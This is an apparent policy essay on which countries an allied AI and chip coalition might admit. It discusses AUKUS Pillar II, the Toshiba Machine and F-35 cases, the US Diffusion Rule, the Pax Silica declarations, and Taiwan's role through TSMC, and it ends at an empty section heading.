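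The Parliament of Australia's *AUKUS Pillar 2* named Japan, South Korea, New Zealand and Canada as the likely candidates and said Taiwan had also expressed interest. While Lloyd Austin was US defence secretary, a senior official told DefenseScoop that Japan was joining one project and that talks were under way with three other countries. In 2025, New Zealand was still considering whether to take part, and its Ministry of Defence's *Background Briefing* for a visit to Washington said officials were looking for commercial opportunities and for projects where the country could add value.

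The Asia Society's *Expand AUKUS Pillar Two* argued that admitting these four would strengthen confidence in the American commitment to the region and tie in countries that want to balance China's military growth. It also said the partners could protect sensitive technology with due care. But the United States Studies Centre's *AUKUS Pillar II is failing in its mission* called the invitations premature. The three members had set aside almost no money specifically for Pillar II, apart from an innovation competition, and were still struggling with security classification among themselves. Some analysts also feared that China would see expansion as escalation.

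Events have so far favoured the sceptics. The AUKUS members announced Pillar II's first "signature project" only on 30 May 2026, more than four and a half years after the partnership began, although Australian ministers said after a Pentagon review that AUKUS was going "full steam ahead" (The Nightly, *Pentagon AUKUS report*). The members will develop payloads for underwater drones, such as sensors and weapons, with deliveries from 2027. The US Department of War's *Joint Statement, AUKUS Defense Ministers' Meeting* includes a promise to narrow the Excluded Technology List but does not mention new partners. The December 2025 list covered some of the know-how for classified payloads and for making underwater drones harder to detect. Unless the members change those entries, parts of the project may still need licences.

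The sums have also been modest. Four companies shared £3 million in the latest British round of the innovation competition, according to the UK government's *Cutting-edge underwater tech for AUKUS forces to be developed through landmark partnership*. An Australian defence official nevertheless said in the Department of Defence's *AUKUS Pillar II Advanced Capabilities webinar transcript* (2026) that the partners were developing capabilities faster than any could alone. Much of the work is classified, so outsiders cannot easily check that claim. In *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), a brief from the Australian think tank ASPI, Bryce Barros warns that Pillar II may go on producing activity without consistently producing equipment that forces can use. He would judge it by how quickly it moves from an agreed need to a first fielded system.

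The candidates may soon get some of the benefit without joining. The State Department is preparing a general licence that would pre-approve certain defence shipments to a group of highly trusted governments, according to ExecutiveGov's *ITAR Sprint Advances General License, Faster Reviews*. If Japan or South Korea were in that group, it would have less reason to want a place in Pillar II, and the three members would have less reason to offer one.

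### A leak from inside: Toshiba Machine

During the Cold War, Western countries and Japan coordinated their export controls through a committee called CoCom, founded in 1949. Its members agreed by informal consensus on what to keep from the Soviet bloc. Each member then licensed its own exporters, and CoCom had no inspectors of its own.

In October 1980 the KGB asked a Japanese trading company, Wako Koeki, for a machine that could make propellers for large vessels. Wako brought in Toshiba Machine, which sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines after describing them to Japanese licensing officials as simpler models. Norway's state-owned Kongsberg supplied the controllers. The machines could cut propellers precisely enough to make submarines quieter and so harder to track. How much they helped is disputed, because Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines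 arrived.

A Wako employee, Hitori Kumagai, reported the sales to CoCom in 1985. Japanese officials at first accepted the company's denials, and the sales became public only in 1987. The police arrested two senior executives, the heads of the parent company resigned, and Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine for three years. Japan increased its penalties for illegal exports and hired more people to enforce its export controls.

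Both Japan and Norway stayed in CoCom. Expelling Japan would have made little sense, because it was a leading maker of machine tools and would have had less reason to control their export outside CoCom. The failure had happened in a company and a licensing office, while both governments remained loyal allies. A coalition that examines only a candidate's foreign policy would miss this kind of risk, so it also needs to know how many inspectors the state employs and whether they physically check shipments.

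### Turkey and the F-35

Turkey joined the F-35 fighter programme in 2002, in the lowest of its three partner tiers, and planned to buy 100 aircraft. Turkish companies made more than 900 of the parts, including sections of the fuselage. In 2017 Turkey agreed to buy the S-400, a Russian air-defence system. American officials feared that Russia, with technicians on hand, could use the system's radar to learn how to detect the F-35. They offered Turkey the American Patriot system instead and warned that it could not have both the S-400 and the F-35. The first Russian equipment arrived in July 2019, and the United States announced Turkey's removal from the programme within days.

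The Pentagon put the cost of replacing the Turkish suppliers at $500 million to $600 million, a small sum for a programme expected to spend more than $400 billion on aircraft. Other companies could make the parts, but the change took time, and the Pentagon kept accepting Turkish parts under existing contracts well after Turkey's removal. Turkey fared much worse. It had paid about $1.4 billion, but the few aircraft already built for it stayed in the United States.

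A partner is easiest to remove when it is easy to replace. The Pentagon could find other firms to machine parts, but nobody could replace TSMC or the South Korean makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as quickly or for a similar sum. A coalition that admitted Taiwan or South Korea as a full member would find it very hard to expel either, whatever its rules. It would depend on them just as heavily if they were only suppliers.

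A club can also suspend a member instead of removing it. Washington suspended Israel from F-35 work in 2005 over its arms dealings with China and later let it return. Turkey might also have been allowed to return if it had given up the Russian system, but that would have meant reversing a major purchase that its president had publicly defended.

### What these clubs looked for, and where AI differs

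Governments in each of these arrangements have wanted much the same things from a partner. Its laws should punish leaks and illegal exports about as severely as their own, and it should vet the people who handle secrets. A history of working together also matters a great deal, partly because each side already knows the other's officials and procedures. The five members of Five Eyes, for example, also make up the Technical Cooperation Program, a defence-research body that began in 1957. Industrial contribution matters most when the partners are building something together, as with the F-35 and AUKUS Pillar II.

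A candidate has the most control over its secrecy laws and vetting. Australia repaired its vetting after 1948 and changed its export law for AUKUS, and Japan has been building a clearance system for more than a decade. A country cannot create a habit of cooperation by passing a law, so any test modelled on Five Eyes puts India and the Gulf monarchies at a disadvantage. Industrial contribution can help a state gain membership but does not guarantee that it keeps it. Turkey made 900 parts for the F-35 and was still removed from the programme.

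Expelling a member would be less effective in an AI coalition than in earlier clubs. A state that loses access to shared intelligence soon has only old reports, and an air force cut off from spare parts and software updates will struggle to keep its aircraft flying. But an expelled state with a full copy of a model's weights could keep running the model on any suitable chips it controlled. The atomic bomb is a closer comparison, because British scientists took home knowledge that Congress could not recall. Even so, Britain needed more than five years to turn that knowledge into a weapon, while copied weights would work immediately. Forethought's plan to divide the encrypted weights among the founders would reduce this danger.

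The people who hold the secrets also differ. Government agencies with cleared staff run signals intelligence, while most researchers at AI companies can do their work without a government clearance. AUKUS offers a partial model. Under its rules for classified items, Australian and British dual nationals can use a sufficiently high clearance from any of the three governments. Its system of Authorized Users vets individual organisations as well as states. An AI coalition could likewise admit a particular data-centre operator or laboratory without admitting the rest of that country's industry.

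The speed of AI development may be the hardest difference to manage. Australia and the United Kingdom, two of the closest US allies, waited three years for an exemption that excludes much of the most sensitive technology. AI developers now replace their best models within months. If a coalition began vetting a new member only when it needed that member's chips or electricity, it could easily finish too late for the most important decisions.

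## The lines Washington drew for AI chips and supply chains

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's Diffusion Rule sorted every country into three groups according to how freely its companies could buy advanced AI chips. The department abandoned the rule four months later, before anyone had to comply with it. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica. Its members now include India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, all of which were outside the Diffusion Rule's favoured group.

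### The 18 favoured partners

The Diffusion Rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world but exempted most buyers in 18 places. The rule's official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), lists them as Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom.

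The bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, gave two criteria. The country's government had to have measures against diversion, meaning the resale or transfer of chips to buyers the United States wants to exclude. It also needed an "ecosystem" that would encourage the country's firms to use advanced AI in the common security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies.

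The bureau's explanation does not assess any individual country, and the first criterion alone cannot account for the list. All 27 members of the European Union share one law on exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, yet the rule favoured ten of them and left out seventeen, including Poland and Portugal. Each member enforces the law itself, so enforcement may have differed, but the excluded governments had no way to tell what to improve.

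Eligibility depended on the company's nationality as well as the data centre's location. A data centre in Japan could use the exemption only if its owner and any parent company had their headquarters in the favoured group. A Singaporean company building one in Tokyo would have needed a licence.

The rule also introduced the first American export controls on model weights. They applied to unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless an openly available model was at least as capable. Companies from the favoured group could receive such weights without a licence if they met security conditions. The bureau would normally refuse licences to everyone else. This is probably the closest the United States has come to naming the countries it would trust with a frontier model.

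### Chip caps for the middle group

The least trusted group consisted of Macau and 22 countries under American arms embargoes, among them China, Russia and Iran. All countries outside this group and the favoured one went into the middle group, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. That put India, Israel, Singapore and all the Gulf monarchies in the same group as almost every poor country.

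The bureau measured chip sales in total processing performance (TPP), a rating of how much computing a chip can do. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates 12 million TPP to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The last column of the table applies that conversion to the limits for the middle group.

| Route | Limit applies to | Limit in TPP | Approximate H100s |
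|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, with notice to the bureau | Each buyer, per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences | Each country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,000 |
| Approved data-centre companies | Each company in each country | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 317,000 |

The bureau would presume approval for ordinary licences until a country reached its cap, then refuse them. A government could double its cap by giving Washington satisfactory assurances about protecting chips. The default cap was the same for every country, so India had the same allowance as Malta.

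This was generous for a small country, since it came to more than half the computing power that Abecassis and colleagues counted in all the G7 countries other than the United States. It was very little for India, or for a Gulf state planning to export computing.

Approved companies mattered more than the country caps. Their chips did not count towards a country's cap, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). By 2027, two such companies could together have installed more than twelve times the cap in a single country. Companies had to pass a security review to be approved, and the bureau set limits on them to keep them about a year behind the largest training clusters.

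Companies from the favoured group could apply for a broader approval that let them build data centres almost anywhere. They could put up to 7 per cent of their AI computing power in any one country outside the group and up to 25 per cent outside it in total, while American companies had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A middle-group state could therefore have hosted very large data centres, as long as the chips belonged to a company that Washington had vetted.

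### Objections and repeal

The UAE, India and Singapore objected to having to stay at least a generation behind the frontier, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026). Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, protested that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The split between EU countries was also hard to square with the single market, in which companies are supposed to be able to trade freely across internal borders.

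Nvidia complained that the rule covered technology already found in gaming computers and would weaken American competitiveness. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents American chip companies, accepted in its formal comments that export controls are an important tool for national security, but it had warned in January that this rule would surrender markets to foreign competitors. Chip companies lose money when they cannot sell chips, but people with no such financial interest also worried that the rule might push buyers towards Chinese suppliers.

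The Commerce Department announced the rescission on 13 May 2025, two days before companies were due to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the requirements would have stifled American innovation. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported that the department also accepted the diplomatic objection. Jeffery Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, still promised to share American AI with "trusted foreign countries", but he did not say which they were.

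The department then struggled to find a replacement. Early in 2026 it drafted a rule that would again have required permission for chip exports worldwide, this time with conditions based mainly on order size. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes quick approval for up to 1,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, and on-site inspections for larger installations. An organisation wanting 200,000 or more in one country would probably have needed security assurances from its government and would have had to invest in AI infrastructure in the United States.

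The administration withdrew the draft on 13 March. A week earlier, the department had insisted that it would not return to the Diffusion Rule, according to *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits* (Eastland, 2026). The old regulations stayed on the books, unenforced, until November 2026.

### Who joined Pax Silica

Seven countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration in December 2025: the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Israel and Singapore had been in the Diffusion Rule's middle group. According to LatestLY's *US Forms Pax Silica With Allies*, the State Department said the initiative was "not about isolating others" and presented it as a way to coordinate with partners that wanted to stay competitive.

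Signing the *Pax Silica Declaration* commits a government to little. The participants say they will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology, and that they understand the importance of cooperating when they enforce their own policies on sensitive technology. They set no conditions for admission and promise no chip licences. They mention frontier models only in a list of fields in which they encourage partnerships. Mother Jones' *Tech Bros and the Trump administration are building an AI empire* (2026), a hostile account of the initiative, calls the text nonbinding.

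The wording seems to have changed. The December version, printed in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, has a paragraph recalling President Trump's call for a new era of economic diplomacy. The copy on the Lithuanian government's website omits that paragraph, which may have made it easier for some European governments to sign.

Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026 and India in February. The Netherlands, home to ASML, which makes machines for manufacturing chips, at first declined to sign despite repeated American requests. By 25 June, the Emirati newspaper The National was listing it as a member, along with Argentina, Costa Rica, Finland, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, Norway, the Philippines and Sweden.

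The EU joined that same week, as the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced on 25 June. The seventeen member states that the Diffusion Rule had left out therefore gained a place through the Commission, whether or not they signed for themselves. In January Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State in charge of Pax Silica, had said that the EU and the US agreed on economic security but deeply diverged on software and AI. A government evidently does not have to share Washington's dislike of AI regulation to be admitted.

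Pax Silica had 25 signatories by August, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF. Mother Jones counted 24 in September, probably because only one of the two counts includes the EU. ITIF distinguishes these signatories from the 35 countries behind the AI Opportunity Statement, a looser text.

Only nine of the Diffusion Rule's 18 favoured partners are among the Pax Silica members The National named in June. That list, which was probably incomplete, omitted Canada, France, Italy and New Zealand. Taiwan takes part in Pax Silica but has not signed the declaration.

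### The San Francisco Declaration

In a January talk transcribed in the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026), Helberg said the members needed to agree on some definitions because, if they were going to tie their supply chains together, the United States did not want to discover that a foreign military owned a partner's biggest port. Ten members adopted shared definitions in the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026.

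They define sensitive technologies by the damage that losing them would do. The full text, in Tulsa Today, covers goods, software, materials, knowledge and means of production that are essential to AI supply chains. These are sensitive if their theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by hostile actors would give those actors "a meaningful military or intelligence advantage" or undue economic leverage over the participants. They are also sensitive if their unauthorised transfer or misuse could put the participants' economic or national security at significant risk.

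The declaration's definition is broad enough to include model weights, high-bandwidth memory and the chemicals used in chip factories, but the declaration mentions none of them. It has no numerical thresholds like those in the Diffusion Rule and names no hostile actor. Israel and South Korea could both accept the definition and still disagree with Washington about whether a particular sale to a Chinese company was dangerous.

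A second definition covers critical infrastructure, such as ports, communications and energy systems, and the digital platforms that manage them. The members are concerned about hostile control and data exposure as well as physical disruption.

The signatories' governments have proposed five working groups:

- policies that favour innovation
- the use of AI in important sectors
- cooperation across the AI supply chain
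- "safe harbors" and supply-chain security hubs
- the security and resilience of AI

Participants at the San Francisco meeting discussed what these groups could deliver within six months, according to *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), a report by WAM, the UAE's state news agency. The declaration gives the groups no budget, deadline or powers.

It also does not require a signatory to change its export laws, admit inspectors or turn down Chinese investment. It has no procedure for dealing with a member that lets chips leak, and the United States does not have to license chips for any other member.

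The table compares how the disputed candidates, and Singapore, fared under each arrangement.

| Candidate | Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Pax Silica Declaration | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Favoured | Takes part without signing | Did not sign |
| South Korea | Favoured | Signed December 2025 | Signed |
| Israel | Middle group | Signed December 2025 | Signed |
| Singapore | Middle group | Signed December 2025 | Signed |
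| Qatar | Middle group | Signed January 2026 | Signed |
| UAE | Middle group | Signed January 2026 | Signed |
| Saudi Arabia | Middle group | Not among the members named in June 2026 | Did not sign |
| India | Middle group | Signed February 2026 | Signed |

Five of America's nine partners in San Francisco came from the middle group. Taiwan did not sign, but neither did most of Pax Silica's members, so its absence is less of a snub than it looks. The ten members that signed were the seven original signatories and three countries that joined within about two months of the launch.

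### From trusted controls to useful contributions

Washington seems to have begun choosing partners for what they can supply rather than how well they guard technology. The Atlantic Council's analysis supports this reading, describing members that appear to have been chosen more deliberately for their capabilities. Japan and South Korea make semiconductors, Australia has minerals, Israel and the United Kingdom design chips, and India has engineers. Qatar and the UAE bring energy and state money, and some of the money is now promised through the Pax Silica Investor Consortium. On this reading, a new member would be admitted for supplying something the group lacks.

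In January, Helberg spoke of recruiting "capable partners" and estimated that the participants had about 76 per cent of the world's semiconductor manufacturing capacity. When his interviewer asked about partners that had also done business with China, he rejected a "purity test", saying the United States would quickly run out of friends if it applied one.

In the same answer, however, he described the approach as "trust but verify" and said that Washington was asking partners to adopt specific and fairly strict safeguards. He also said that the level of trust required depended on what a country would handle. Minerals were much less sensitive than chipmaking, so good relations with Beijing would probably not rule out a mineral-rich country such as Kazakhstan, which had joined by June.

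The Atlantic Council doubts that Pax Silica goes far enough in building a coalition on what its members contribute. When it had eleven members, they still depended on outsiders for many of their minerals, and there was no plan for moving skilled workers between them. Members get "concierge" help with buying American AI products, but their companies appeared to be ineligible to join the consortia that sell those products abroad under a Commerce Department programme. A coalition built on contributions would presumably want its members to do more than buy American products.

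American chip policy gives a stronger reason to think that trust in a state's controls still matters. On 16 November, the day after Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration, the Commerce Department released a rule requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The department cited "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", as The Vanguard USA reported, and threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion. The same rule formally repealed the Diffusion Rule.

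Singapore was a founding member of Pax Silica and had just signed a joint promise to protect sensitive technology, yet the department still did not trust it to keep chips from China. The rule also restored older licence requirements that cover Qatar and the UAE. American companies are largely exempt in the five newly listed countries if the exporter reports the shipments, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Washington took a similar approach to the middle group under the Diffusion Rule, relying more on the company that owned the chips than on the state where they were located.

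Access to models has been no easier for members. In June 2026, the month the EU signed, the Commerce Department made Anthropic disable access to its newest models for all foreign nationals, according to The National. That included citizens of every Pax Silica partner. A State Department representative saw no contradiction, telling the newspaper that the coalition was based on the understanding that American dominance and the protection of critical technologies go together.

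Pax Silica could be less selective than the Diffusion Rule because membership gives states little they could misuse. Joining its nonbinding declaration gives Qatar no chips, whereas a place in the Diffusion Rule's favoured group would have let Qatari companies buy them almost freely. India or the UAE could reasonably cite its membership as evidence that Washington values what it supplies, but not that Washington would let it hold part of a frontier model's weights, as the Diffusion Rule would have allowed companies in Taiwan and South Korea to do.

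## Taiwan and its chip factories

Taiwan makes almost all of the world's leading AI chips, so it has a stronger industrial case for membership than any other disputed candidate. It is also a democracy with its own courts, army and export controls. But China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force, and the United States, like most countries, has no formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan. A coalition that admitted Taiwan would take on part of that dispute.

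### Why AI chips pass through TSMC

Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* identifies three things an AI chip needs that are hard to make: dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating; high-bandwidth memory, which comes mainly from South Korea; and advanced packaging, which joins the two. TSMC makes over 90 per cent of the most advanced chips used in AI, according to DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026). TSMC also runs CoWoS, the packaging process that most of these chips use.

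Chipmakers label each generation of their technology in nanometres. A smaller number means a newer process, although the label no longer measures any particular part of the chip. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a 4-nanometre process and its newer Rubin chips use a 3-nanometre one. TSMC began making 2-nanometre chips in volume in late 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, these chips brought in 8 per cent of its revenue from wafers, the silicon discs on which it makes chips, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*.

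A rival could not catch up quickly however much it spent. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that it now takes five to seven years to develop a new process, build the factories and reach high volume.

Packaging currently limits the supply of AI chips more than die production does. Epoch AI calculates that the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025 but only about 12 per cent of its advanced dies. TSMC could therefore make more AI dies by making fewer for phones, but it has hardly any packaging capacity to divert from other products. Tom's Hardware's *Why TSMC grew four times faster than its foundry rivals in 2025* puts CoWoS capacity at about 80,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, up from 35,000 a year earlier, with a target of around 130,000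 by the end of 2026. TSMC's expansion towards that target relies on new packaging plants in Chiayi and Tainan, both in Taiwan.

### What the plants in Arizona can replace

TSMC's first factory in Arizona has made 4-nanometre chips since late 2024, and these now include Nvidia's Blackwell, according to BOL News' *Trump to headline TSMC's next expansion Phoenix operations event in Arizona*. The company has finished building a second factory, which should start volume production in the third quarter of 2027. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that a third will receive its equipment from September 2027 and that work has begun on the site of a fourth. In July 2026 TSMC raised its planned investment in the state by $100 billion, to $265 billion.

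The American plants will still trail those in Taiwan for years. The second Arizona factory will use the 3-nanometre process, so the United States will not make chips of Rubin's generation until about a year after Nvidia began shipping them. TSMC has also applied for a tax break on a possible factory in Texas, which would start making 2-nanometre chips in 2031, six years after Taiwan did. By then, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn't make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*, TSMC's next full generation should have been in volume production for about three years.

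Making the dies in Arizona still leaves chip production dependent on Taiwan. When Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Blackwell wafer made in Arizona in October 2025, it still had to be sent to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC plans to build packaging plants in Arizona as well, but 13 of the nearly 20 chipmaking and packaging plants it is developing worldwide are in Taiwan, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC's A.I. Demand Surges* (2026).

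### Whether supply contracts are enough

In peacetime, contracts already get American companies most of what they want. Nvidia has reportedly secured more than 60 per cent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity for 2025 and 2026. TSMC earns about 77 per cent of its revenue from the American market, according to United Daily News' *TSMC's Arizona plant to hold expansion ceremony on 4 December*, so it could hardly afford to turn American customers away.

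MacAskill's plan also assumes that chips can come from outside the founding group. Forethought's reasons for the United States to join include priority access to the best chips and the chance to persuade TSMC to expand. The draft treaty invites companies worth more than $1 trillion to buy shares. TSMC qualifies, so it could become a non-voting shareholder even if Taiwan did not join.

The coalition would also want to keep TSMC's chips from China, and American law already blocks many of them. TSMC's factories use American equipment and software, which lets Washington require licences for chips made in Taiwan. In 2020 it used this power to stop TSMC from supplying the Chinese company Huawei. The controls later failed at least once. In 2024 researchers took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a die made by TSMC, which had apparently produced it for a different Chinese customer, Sophgo. TSMC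 stopped shipments to Sophgo, which denied any business relationship with Huawei. Taiwan's government added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its own export-control list only in June 2025.

Better customer checks would help prevent another such case, and Taiwan could agree to them without becoming a member. Membership would matter more if the coalition asked Taiwan for a real sacrifice. Forethought raises the possibility that TSMC would sell its most advanced chips only to the AGI project. Taiwan would then lose other customers, and perhaps face Chinese retaliation, because of a policy it had no vote on. Its government might reasonably refuse, even if TSMC had signed a contract.

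### The leak of TSMC's 2-nanometre secrets

In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three engineers over the theft of secrets about the 2-nanometre process. One of them, Chen Li-ming, had left TSMC for the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chipmaking machines. Prosecutors said he got two former colleagues to give him confidential information so that Tokyo Electron could improve its etching machines and win orders for the new production lines. The prosecutors asked for prison sentences of up to 14 years, and in December they charged the subsidiary as well. Tokyo Electron said it had dismissed the employee and had found no evidence that the company organised the theft.

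TSMC detected the leak itself and reported it, and prosecutors filed the first charges within weeks. This was their first case under a 2022 amendment to the National Security Act that protects "core key technologies". Taiwan responded better than Japan did in the Toshiba Machine case, when officials at first believed the company.

The alleged beneficiary was Japanese, and Japan would belong to almost any allied coalition. In November 2025 TSMC also sued a retired senior vice-president, Lo Wei-jen, who had joined the American chipmaker Intel, over the possible transfer of trade secrets. Intel rejected the allegations. Admitting Taiwan would do little about such leaks, because companies in allied countries would still compete with one another.

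Chinese spying on Taiwan's government is a separate problem, and a more serious one for a project that shares model weights. Taiwan charged 64 people with spying for China in 2024, up from 10 in 2022. In September 2025 a court convicted four former staff members of the ruling party, including one who had been an aide to the foreign minister. The convictions are evidence that Taiwan looks for spies, but they don't reveal how many it misses. TSMC can make chips for the coalition without Taiwan's government seeing any of the coalition's secrets, but a founder under Forethought's plan would hold part of the weights.

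### A blockade or a war

Taiwan imports about 95 per cent of its energy. Gas generates nearly half of its electricity, and the law has required importers to keep only 11 days of gas in reserve. China could therefore threaten the factories by stopping tankers, without invading. An invasion would probably stop production. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that nobody could take control of the company by force, because its factories depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States.

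Existing models would keep running on chips already in data centres, but growth would stop. American companies would have to rely on Arizona's output and whatever Samsung and Intel could add, and the shortage would worsen with each month that developers had expected to expand. China would lose less than it once would have, because American export controls already keep TSMC's best AI chips from most Chinese buyers.

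The argument for admitting Taiwan is that membership might make a blockade less likely by giving more countries a formal stake in the island's defence. Neither a contract nor a vote in the coalition would reopen the shipping lanes once a blockade began. The United States ended its defence treaty with Taiwan in 1980, and the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 commits it to supplying defensive weapons but not to fighting. President Trump has called arms sales to Taiwan a "very good negotiating chip", according to Fair Observer's *Taiwan's Fate*. Taiwan might be harder to bargain over if it were a formal partner in America's most important technology project.

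The coalition's other members already depend heavily on Taiwan's chips. If that isn't enough to make them fight for Taiwan, giving it a seat on the coalition's board probably wouldn't be either, unless the treaty included a promise to defend it. Few of the likely members would sign such a treaty.

China would also have time to react while the members negotiated. In 2021 it downgraded relations with Lithuania and blocked Lithuanian goods because the country had let Taiwan open an office under the name "Taiwanese". It also pressured foreign companies that used Lithuanian parts. Germany, Japan and South Korea trade far more with China than Lithuania did, so China could hurt them more, though it would also hurt itself more. Observer reports that TSMC has begun exploring equipment with fewer rare-earth components in case Chinese export restrictions disrupt its supplies.

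### Taking part without recognition

Taiwan's legal status is less of an obstacle to admission than it appears. Under the Taiwan Relations Act, American laws that refer to foreign countries also apply to Taiwan. The two governments deal through nominally private offices, the American Institute in Taiwan and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office. These offices have signed many agreements, including one on civil nuclear cooperation that took effect in 2014, so the United States has long been able to share sensitive technology with a government it does not recognise.

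A treaty among several states is harder, because the other members also recognise Beijing and would not want their signatures to imply that Taiwan is a state. International bodies have found various ways around this.

| Body | Taiwan's status | China's entry | What Taiwan gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian Development Bank | Founder in 1966, listed as "Taipei, China" since 1986 | 1986 | Shares and votes |
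| Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) | Member since 1991 as "Chinese Taipei" | 1991 | A seat at meetings, though its president does not attend |
| World Trade Organization (WTO) | Member since 2002 as a separate customs territory | 2001 | Full membership |
| Pax Silica | Non-signatory participant since 2026 | Not a participant | A place at summits |

The WTO's rules are the most useful model for a treaty. They admit any customs territory that runs its own trade policy, whether or not it is a state, and an AI treaty could likewise admit any territory that runs its own export controls. The Asian Development Bank's voting system is the closest to Forethought's plan, since most votes depend on how many shares a member holds.

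A seat of this kind can still be humiliating. When China hosted the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Taiwan's foreign minister complained that China had sent Taiwan's invitation only by email. Taiwan sent Stan Shih, a co-founder of the computer company Acer, in place of President Lai Ching-te.

Taiwan's position in Pax Silica has improved only slightly since the launch. The State Department's first list of participants, in December 2025, left it out. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, then insisted that Taiwan had been "at the table", according to the Taipei Times (2025). *US Says Pax Silica May Add New Partners in Early 2026* (Chen, Wu and Gorin) reports that Washington classed Taiwan as a "guest contributor" with the EU, Canada and the OECD.

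On 27 January 2026 the two unofficial offices signed a joint statement in which Taiwan endorsed the principles of the Pax Silica Declaration without signing the declaration. Domino Theory's *Taiwan-U.S. Trade Deal* describes Taiwan as the only "non-signatory participant". The EU signed in June, and Taiwan sent a deputy minister to that month's summit, again as a non-signatory participant. Taiwan had still not signed by late November, according to *Taiwanese firms waiting to see US commitment before betting on Pax Silica* (2026).

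American officials have hinted that Taiwan may sign the declaration one day, as the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* notes, but BowerGroupAsia's *Taiwan and US Announce Moves To Boost Supply Chain Security* calls Taiwan's unusual status as a non-signing participant "part of the design". Either way, Taiwan has lost little in practice, because the declaration promises its signatories little. It would lose more in an AGI project, where a participant that had not signed would presumably have no vote, shares or claim on the models.

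### Leaving Taiwan out for China's sake

MacAskill would let Taiwan join later but not as a founder, because he thinks this would make China more likely to take part.

China has much larger reasons to stay out of the coalition than Taiwan's place among the founders. It would have to ask permission to train its most powerful models and let outsiders check that those models could not automate AI research. It could never buy enough shares to outvote the United States. A Chinese government willing to accept all that might not refuse to join because of Taiwan.

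Suppose, for illustration, that China had a 10 per cent chance of joining if Taiwan were an ordinary member and a 5 per cent chance if Taiwan were a founder. Keeping Taiwan out of the founding group would then be worthwhile only if China's membership were at least twenty times as valuable as Taiwan's founding seat. It could be that valuable. MacAskill worries that a project without China could lead to a race or a conflict, and preventing a war between nuclear powers would be worth a great deal. But if Taiwan's status made no difference to China's decision, keeping Taiwan out of the founding group would offend an essential supplier without any benefit to the coalition.

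China joined the Asian Development Bank even though Taiwan was already a member, but Taiwan has had to wait when both were outside an organization. Taiwan, a founder of the bank, stayed in after China insisted on a new name for it, though it skipped two annual meetings in protest. Taiwan applied to the WTO in 1990, but the members had agreed that China should enter first, and Taiwan had to wait until 2002. Both governments applied to join the Pacific trade agreement CPTPP in September 2021, and by the end of 2025 its members had opened negotiations with neither.

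This makes MacAskill's offer of later entry less reassuring. His rules give Taiwan some protection, because refusing a willing investor is a major decision and China alone could not buy enough votes to block Taiwan. But China could make Taiwan's exclusion a condition of its own entry, and the founders might agree.

A better reason to keep Taiwan out of the founding group is that if China took the island, it might capture Taiwan's share of the encrypted weights and its access to the kill switches. MacAskill's published plan does not give this reason. One share of the weights would be useless without the others, but China could use a kill switch to do immediate damage in the middle of a war.

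Ordinary membership avoids that danger, and a large enough investment would still give Taiwan a seat on the board of governors that MacAskill proposes. Taiwan could pay for its shares partly in chips, since members may contribute goods and services as well as money.

### What Taiwan gets for moving its factories

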